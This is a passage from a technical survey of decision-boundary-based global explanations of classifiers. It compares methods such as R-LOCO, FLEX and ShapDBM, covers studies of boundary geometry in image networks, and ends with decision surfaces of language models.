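R-LOCO can also explain either a score or a decision. With squared error and the bank's score, removing income raises the error by 0.09 on average and removing $z$ raises it by 0.0033, so $z$ has 1/28 of the total importance, compared with 1/7 under SHAP. With accuracy and the bank's decisions, its share is zero.

A new input joins the closest cluster in feature space, but the published formula measures closeness by adding up the distances to all of a cluster's members, which favours small clusters. Suppose an input is at an average distance of 1 from the members of a cluster of 90 and 5 from those of a cluster of 10. The totals are 90 and 50, so the input joins the cluster that is further away on average. Averaging the distances instead of adding them up would fix this.

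Amoukou and Brunel also tested XGBoost models on two real datasets, about diabetes and Californian housing. For each method, they set the highest-ranked features to zero and measured how much the model's error grew. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data, where clustering SHAP values and averaging them within each group was no better than using the individual SHAP values. On the housing data, R-LOCO was best at finding the three most important features, but another regional method was slightly better beyond the top three. Setting a feature to zero can create an unrealistic input, so the test partly measures how the model behaves on data it was not trained for.

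### Counting changes in counterfactuals

The methods above start from attributions, while FLEX counts changes in counterfactuals and so explains decisions. Keshtmand and colleagues compared its global rankings with SHAP's for two random forests, one trained on the Addis Ababa accident data and the other on 4,269 loan applications. They do not report rank correlations, but the rankings in their tables have a Spearman correlation of 0.77 for the accidents and about 0.75 for the loans, where 1 means identical rankings.

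| Data | Feature | Rank in FLEX | Rank in SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Driving experience | 1 | 3 |
| Accidents | Type of junction | 3 | 1 |
| Accidents | Light conditions | 8 | 5 |
| Loans | Credit score | 1 | 1 |
| Loans | Number of dependents | 4 (tied) | 9 |
| Loans | Bank assets | 4 (tied) | 8 |
| Loans | Residential assets | 10 | 6 |

Both methods rank credit score, loan term and loan amount as the top three features for the loans. The ranks differ widely only for features that matter little by either measure. The number of dependents changed in 8% of counterfactuals and residential assets in 4%, compared with 76% for the credit score. FLEX can also ignore changes below a chosen size, and doing so showed that the credit score often changed only slightly.

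In the regional comparison, LIME and FLEX had the same top two features for inexperienced drivers, driving experience and weather. For experienced drivers, LIME gave more weight to the weather, while FLEX's top feature was reportedly junction type. But in Keshtmand and colleagues' table of feature values for the same accidents, the type of collision changed in more of the counterfactuals (50%) than the type of junction did (44%). The regional frequencies, each based on only five accidents, differed considerably from the global ones, with correlations of 0.35 for experienced drivers and 0.50 for inexperienced ones.

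BoCSoR's rankings mostly agreed with SHAP's, so using counterfactuals may not change a single ranking much. When rankings differ, the difference alone does not show which is right. *CID* (2025), which describes another counterfactual-based measure, notes that importance methods can rank features differently even for the same model and data, partly because some involve randomness.

### The comparison that is missing

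No published study appears to compare clustered boundary points with clustered attributions of ordinary predictions on the same classifier. BoXoR-C compares two groupings of the same boundary cases, while CohEx and R-LOCO compare ways of grouping ordinary inputs. The tests of E-Map come closest, but the methods it was tested against either explained a few representative inputs or averaged SHAP values.

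A useful experiment would compare three methods using the same classifier, inputs and number of groups. The first would cluster attributions of the score, the second attributions of the decision, and the third boundary points. The second method is needed to tell whether a difference between the other two comes from measuring at the boundary or from explaining decisions instead of scores.

Amoukou and Brunel's first function could be made into a classifier with a known structure by approving inputs for which it is at least 0. Where feature 6 is negative, the boundary is $x_1 + x_2 = 0$, and where it is positive, the boundary is $x_3 + x_4 = 0$. A third piece lies at $x_6 = 0$, wherever the two sums have opposite signs. A boundary summary should therefore find three groups, one of which gives all its weight to feature 6. Clustering attributions would more likely produce two groups that both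 give feature 6 some weight. Either result could be a correct description, so the experimenters would have to decide in advance what the explanation is for. Adding a feature like $z$ would test whether each method ignores features that affect the score but never change a decision.

The experiment should also measure fidelity on real inputs held back from the search, agreement between repeated runs, and the number of queries. To measure fidelity, each method would need a rule for placing a new input in a group and predicting its class. Boundary methods could place the input in the group of its nearest boundary point and predict its class from the side of the boundary it is on.

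Explanations with the same number of groups can differ in how varied they are, since two groups can have nearly identical weights. *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport* (Hill, Bone and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of this variety. It compares the explanations for a dataset with a reference set spread evenly over the possible explanations, and is highest when every input gets the same explanation. Hill and colleagues suggest choosing the less varied of two methods that are equally faithful to the model. The measure does not assess whether the explanations are correct, so it could supplement the fidelity test but not replace it.

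Ibrahim and colleagues' artificial data would be a harder test for boundary methods because the two kinds of input occupy separate squares with no data between them. If the search bisects random pairs from opposite classes, half of the pairs connect one square to the other, and many of the resulting boundary points could lie in the empty space between the squares.

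## What a boundary summary reveals and what it hides

Suppose a bank requires an income of 3 from employees and savings of 2 from pensioners. With equal numbers of both, a global ranking may give income and savings similar weights, although no applicant has to meet both requirements. If the search keeps each applicant's status fixed, a boundary summary has one group for income, containing only employees, and one for savings, containing only pensioners. A reader can see both rules and which applicants each one affects.

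A summary can also show that a feature matters in only one direction of change. The original loan rule requires both enough income and enough savings. Suppose most refused applicants have ample savings but incomes just below 3, while most approved applicants have high incomes but savings just above 2. The smallest changes that reverse these decisions raise income for refused applicants and lower savings for approved ones. This comparison needs the nearest boundary point for each applicant, because BoXoR-C's undo test can give different features for the two directions even at a single boundary point.

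Finally, a summary can show where explanations are unstable. An approved applicant at (5, 4.1) is 2 away from the income edge and 2.1 from the savings edge. If savings fall to 3.9, the savings edge becomes the nearest, and an explanation based on the nearest boundary point switches from income alone to savings alone. A reader who has both groups can see that the applicant's distances to them are nearly equal.

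### Finding the training cases behind a misprediction

Rasouli and Yu, in *Explainable Debugger for Black-box Machine Learning Models*, used groups of cases with similar attributions to investigate why a classifier gets some of its own training cases wrong. The two researchers, from the University of Oslo, describe their method as using the decision boundary, but it collects no boundary points. It has four steps:

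1. Compute Shapley values for every training case.
2. For a mispredicted case, find the training cases with the most similar Shapley values.
3. Choose ten of these neighbours that differ in which features matter, and explain each with an if-then rule.
4. Plot how the prediction varies with each feature among the neighbours.

To test whether the neighbours really influence the misprediction, Rasouli and Yu reversed the neighbours' labels, retrained the classifier and checked whether its answer for the mispredicted case changed. They compared neighbours with similar Shapley values, similar feature values and similar predicted probabilities. These are the shares of mispredicted cases for which the answer changed:

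| Data and number of neighbours | Classifier | Shapley values | Feature values | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 2,000 | Gradient boosting | 97.5% | 54.8% | 19.5% |
| | Logistic regression | 33.4% | 20.9% | 7.7% |
| | Neural network | 83.0% | 69.0% | 34.9% |
| German Credit, 200 | Gradient boosting | 93.3% | 74.2% | 16.3% |
| | Logistic regression | 99.0% | 75.5% | 25.4% |
| | Neural network | 87.4% | 77.3% | 19.1% |
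| COMPAS, 500 | Gradient boosting | 92.4% | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| | Logistic regression | 72.6% | 47.2% | 10.6% |
| | Neural network | 89.8% | 81.9% | 22.3% |

Neighbours with similar Shapley values had the most influence in all nine tests, which may be partly due to their labels. Shapley values add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, so cases with similar values tend to have the same predicted class and mostly the same label. Reversing all those labels pushes the classifier in one direction. Neighbours in feature space are more likely to include both classes, so the effects of reversing their labels partly cancel out. The test also changes a lot of the data, reversing 200 of 800 training labels for German Credit.

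In one example, a gradient boosting classifier predicted a low income for someone who earned more than $50,000. It had made the same mistake for five of the ten chosen neighbours. Weekly working hours appeared in the rules for five of the six mispredicted people, but in only one of the rules for the five correctly predicted neighbours. Rasouli and Yu suggest examining how working hours and age are related in each class, and perhaps combining them into a new feature. The rules for the mispredicted people were also longer. The researchers attribute this to those people being close to the boundary, although they did not measure the distance.

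Rasouli and Yu looked for bias in a neural network trained on COMPAS to predict reoffending. Among the neighbours of one mispredicted person, race changed the predicted probability by up to 0.3. They call this strong evidence of bias, but the plot treats race as a number from 0 to 5, so the shape of the plot depends on an arbitrary ordering of the categories. The predicted probability also rose with age and fell with the number of previous offences, the opposite of what one would expect. Either this neighbourhood is unusual or the plots show the probability of not reoffending, in which case the effect of race would also be reversed. The result is a good reason to investigate further, but it covers only one neighbourhood. Rasouli and Yu left practical use to future work, so they did not test whether correcting the data they flagged would improve a classifier.

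### Confidence away from the boundary

Two models with the same boundary have the same boundary summary, even if their confidence differs greatly. Let $f$ be the loan score, $\min(\text{income} - 3,\ \text{savings} - 2)$. Suppose one model gives an approval probability of $1/(1+e^{-f})$ and another gives $1/(1+e^{-10f})$. Both approve an applicant at (3.2, 5), the first with a probability of 55% and the second with 88%. If the bank sends every approval below 80% to a member of staff, it sends this applicant under the first model but not the second, and the summary doesn't show this difference.

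A simple check is to plot the gap between the two highest class scores for a set of real inputs. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) compares retrained networks by the distribution of these gaps. In the loan example, every gap is ten times as large in the second model as in the first. Two models can have the same distribution but large gaps for different people, so it is also useful to compare them case by case.

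A summary can also miss class changes between its sampled points, such as a small pocket of refusals well inside the approved region. Measuring fidelity on new inputs can expose such a pocket if some of those inputs fall inside it.

### Missing subgroups and misleading group sizes

BoCSoR and BoXoR-C keep only the cases closest to the opposite class, so a cutoff at the 20th percentile can discard a whole subgroup.

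In the example with employees and pensioners, suppose the bank refuses 80 employees and 20 pensioners. The refused employees are between 0.3 and 0.7 away from the nearest approved applicant, while the pensioners are all 2 away. The cutoff keeps 20 employees and no pensioners, so the summary shows only the income rule. Raising the cutoff to the 80th percentile keeps all 80 employees but still no pensioners.

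Comparing the selected cases with all cases would reveal the problem if someone thought to check employment status. Applying the cutoff within each subgroup would then keep 16 employees and 4 pensioners. To look for subgroups that nobody has identified, one can run the search on a random sample of all cases, without a cutoff, and see whether new groups appear.

Group sizes can mislead too, because they count boundary points and one person can produce many. Suppose a bank approves 95 applicants at (5, 6), refuses four at (1, 6) for low income, and refuses one at (5, 1) for low savings. Bisecting all 475 pairs of approved and refused applicants puts 95 points, or 20% of the total, on the savings edge, all from the same refused applicant. A reader who took the 20% as a share of the 100 applicants would think the savings edge was the relevant edge for 20 people.

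The remedy is to assign each person to the group of their nearest boundary point and report the number of people next to the number of points. Here the income group has 99 people and the savings group has one. If the summary is meant to help refused applicants, it also needs to count them separately, with four in the income group and one in the savings group.

### Curvature within a group

Averaging the normal vectors in a group hides how much they vary. One way to check is to compute the length of the average:

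$$R = \left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} n_m \right\rVert$$

Each $n_m$ has length 1, so $R$ is 1 if all the normals point the same way and smaller otherwise. For points spread evenly along a quarter of a circle, the average normal is (0.64, 0.64) and $R$ is 0.90. For a group with half its points on each edge of the loan rule, the average normal is (0.5, 0.5) and $R$ is 0.71.

A low $R$ can come from a smooth curve, several flat pieces or noisy estimates. Splitting the group in two helps to tell these apart. With the two loan edges, $R$ rises to 1 in both halves. With the quarter circle, it rises only to 0.97, and each further split brings it closer to 1. If the variation is random noise, splitting the group by position hardly changes $R$.

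Curvature can also be measured at a single boundary point, as how fast the normal turns as one moves along the boundary. With $n$ features there are $n-1$ of these rates, called principal curvatures, one for each of $n-1$ perpendicular directions. A saddle-shaped boundary curves towards the input in one direction and away from it in another, so its average curvature can be zero even though it is far from flat.

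### The boundary around an image

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured distances and curvatures for image classifiers. They used 100 test images from CIFAR-10, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. They studied two network designs, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, each with ordinary and with adversarial training. For each image, they searched for boundary points as follows:

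1. Find the smallest change that alters the class while keeping every pixel within its permitted range.
2. Find the smallest such change at right angles to the first.
3. Continue until there are 50 changes, each at right angles to all the earlier ones.
4. Combine these directions at random and use bisection to find the boundary along each combination.

The search is approximate, but it found boundaries close to the images in many directions. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the paper's accuracy figures imply that a change of length 0.25 was enough to change the predicted class of 98 of the 100 images in the first direction and 89 in the tenth. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, a change of this length shifts each value by about one brightness step out of 255. After adversarial training, the same length was enough for 12 images in the first direction and none in the tenth.

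The boundary was also usually close between these directions. As Paiton and colleagues combined more of the 50 directions, the average distance to the boundary grew smoothly and at a slowing rate, although for some images the boundary was much further away in places. They included only boundary points within the permitted pixel range, and found such points for at least 40% of the random directions with ordinary training and 60% with adversarial training.

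They measured curvature for 50 of the images and the first ten directions, using networks with smooth units because the boundaries of ReLU networks consist of flat pieces. The boundary curved more at the adversarial points than at points between two test images. Adversarial training made it flatter at both kinds of point. Every boundary point they examined had both positive and negative principal curvatures, so averaging them would have hidden part of the curvature.

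Adversarial training also made the mix of neighbouring classes more varied for eight of the ten classes with ResNet-50 and for six with WideResNet-70. The main patterns for distance and curvature were similar in the two designs. They were also largely the same for networks trained on handwritten digits, including when Paiton and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds.

These results suggest that, for images, the choice of boundary points can determine what a summary shows. Each of the 50 changes is an action, and all are at right angles to one another. If they are scaled to length 1, every pair is $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the distances give a clustering algorithm no basis for grouping any two of them. A search for the nearest boundary point would keep only the first action, even though the next few may be barely longer. Bisection between test images would find other, flatter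 parts of the boundary. Paiton and colleagues did not compute attributions or group the points, so it is unknown how much the resulting summaries would differ.

### Boundary points far from any data

Boundary points far from any data can form their own groups in a summary, such as one for 19-year-olds with 25 years in the same job. With images, the boundary can lie outside the range of possible pixel values. Paiton and colleagues found this for their ordinary network trained on handwritten digits, in about 90% of random directions when they combined six directions.

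A search that starts from random inputs may also find few pairs with different classes. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) proves that a sufficiently smooth network gives nearly the same output for almost all images made of random pixels. This guarantee weakens as the network becomes more sensitive to small changes.

To check for unrealistic points, one can measure the distance from each boundary point to, for example, its fifth-nearest real case, and compare it with the same distance for real cases. One can then remove unusually isolated points and recompute the summary. If a group disappears, it described only regions without data. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) provides some support for measuring both distance to the boundary and distance to real data. It found that an input's distance to the boundary helps to predict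 how its counterfactuals behave, and that adding a measure of nearby data density improves the prediction.

### Maps in two dimensions

A boundary map is a picture of the classifier's regions. A program projects the data onto a plane and trains an inverse projection, which turns any point on the plane into an input. The classifier labels this input, and the program colours the point by its label. The map shows which regions are next to each other, but it gives no feature weights.

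Sohns, Garth and Leitte (2023) explain in *Decision Boundary Visualization for Counterfactual Reasoning* that maps which use nonlinear projections to reduce many features to two preserve how regions connect but distort the boundary's shape and its distance from the data. They instead use flat slices through the feature space, which keep distances accurate. But a slice may miss the boundary, just as a line at savings of 1 in the loan example meets only refusals. If each slice varies two features, the number of possible pairs also grows quickly, reaching 91 with 14 features.

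Wang, Dennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *LCIP* that existing inverse projection methods produce inputs from a fixed surface within the data space, so a map shows the boundary only where it crosses that surface. Their method lets the user move the surface towards chosen data points and explore more of the space.

Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2024), in *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps*, add the missing distances by using an adversarial attack to estimate how far the input for each point on the map is from the boundary in the original space. Their digit classifier was highly confident almost everywhere on the map, yet some whole regions were close to a boundary. Adding ten mislabelled examples from one of these regions to 5,000 training examples visibly changed the map.

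Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026), in *ShapDBM*, project the Shapley values of the data instead of the data themselves. This places images near each other if the classifier relies on similar features, even when the images look different. The researchers measured map accuracy as the share of images that land in a region of the class the classifier predicts for them:

| Data | Classifier accuracy | Map from the data | Map from Shapley values |
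|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| Four classes of photographs (CIFAR-4) | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

The improvement for house numbers is large. The ordinary map was broken into many small islands, which made the classifier look worse than it was. But the Shapley map was slightly less accurate on the other two datasets, and for the photographs both maps were wrong more than half the time. Computing the Shapley values is also slow. It took about 21 hours for the house numbers, although a sample of 10,000 images gave similar accuracy in about three.

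The inverse projection reproduced the original images less well from Shapley values. Watkin and colleagues consider this an advantage because the map covers inputs further from the data. However, many points on the map may therefore represent images that would never occur.

The map of house numbers showed separate regions for light, grey and dark versions of the digit 3. Watkin and colleagues then filtered the images of 3s and 7s to keep only their edges, retrained the classifier and gained 1.3% in accuracy. An earlier study that filtered every class gained 0.65%. The comparison is hard to interpret without knowing how Watkin and colleagues treated the test images, because using the true class to decide which of those to filter would give the classifier information about the correct label.

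Retraining can also change the boundary itself. Somepalli and colleagues drew the regions of image classifiers and found that different network designs had visibly different boundaries, while retraining the same design gave similar ones. The main exception was networks only just large enough to fit their training data, whose boundaries broke into many small regions that differed after each training run.

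*Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) measures this variability as the probability that two retrained networks disagree about an input:

$$\text{AV} = \Pr\big(\hat y_{\theta}(x) \ne \hat y_{\theta'}(x)\big)$$

Here $\hat y_{\theta}(x)$ and $\hat y_{\theta'}(x)$ are the classes that two independently trained networks predict for a randomly chosen input $x$. If they disagree on 6 of 200 test inputs, the estimated disagreement rate is 3%. A low rate does not guarantee similar boundary summaries, because the boundaries can still differ where there are no test inputs. It is therefore worth recomputing the summary for each retrained network to check whether the same groups appear.

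### Image classifiers and language models

There appear to be no boundary summaries of image classifiers or language models from 2025 or 2026. The closest method for images is *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024), which also builds a global explanation from counterfactuals. It generates counterfactuals for individual images and uses language models to turn the differences into written explanations of the whole classifier. It then edits images to test whether each proposed explanation affects the classifier's predictions. In the later journal version, Zablocki and colleagues report that GIFT found classification rules and unexpected biases in tests on artificial scenes, faces and driving scenes.

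Other recent methods share only parts of the procedure:

- Mirror-CFE, from Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, uses the boundary in a classifier's internal feature space, but it explains one image at a time.
- *DifCluE* (2025) groups the images within each class and creates counterfactuals along a direction for each group. It clusters ordinary inputs, not boundary points.
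- *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) looks for concepts, described in words, that switch a classifier's answer between "private" and "public" for an image. It uses them to find biases in the data.
- DEXTER, from Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, writes global explanations based on artificial images that strongly activate a class, so it does not use the boundary.

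For language models, the number of possible outputs is a major obstacle. In *Decision Potential Surface*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat every possible output text as a class, which gives about $10^{169{,}790}$ classes for one model with 8 billion parameters. They report that earlier studies either used simple tasks, such as choosing between two answers, or used "decision boundary" as a metaphor.

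Their own method measures how close the two most likely outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$, are for a prompt $x$:

$$\Phi(x) = \big(\log P(y_1 \mid x) - \log P(y_2 \mid x)\big)^2$$

The value is zero on the boundary, where the two outputs are equally likely. Since nobody can list every output, Liang and colleagues sample some and compare the two most likely in the sample. When they checked smaller samples against a reference estimate from 20,000 outputs, the error with 10,000 outputs was below 64 with 90% confidence. An error close to 64 could make a tie look like a difference of 8 in log probability, as if one output were about 3,000 times as likely as the other. The method is therefore better suited to comparing models than to locating individual boundary points. A single next token (a word or part of a word) requires no sampling, because the model gives the probability of every token.

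Liang and colleagues used it to compare models before and after alignment training, which teaches them, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. On a set of harmful requests, the surface formed by these values was smoother and flatter after training. They also found that some methods for making a model forget part of its training data left the surface jagged, even for unrelated prompts. Unlike a boundary summary, the surface shows how closely outputs compete, but it does not show which parts of a prompt determine the answer.

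A boundary summary would be more practical for a language model that only has to answer yes or no. Ordinary bisection still would not work on the text, because no prompt is halfway between two others. One alternative is to change one word at a time until the answer switches, then group the prompts by the words that caused the switch.
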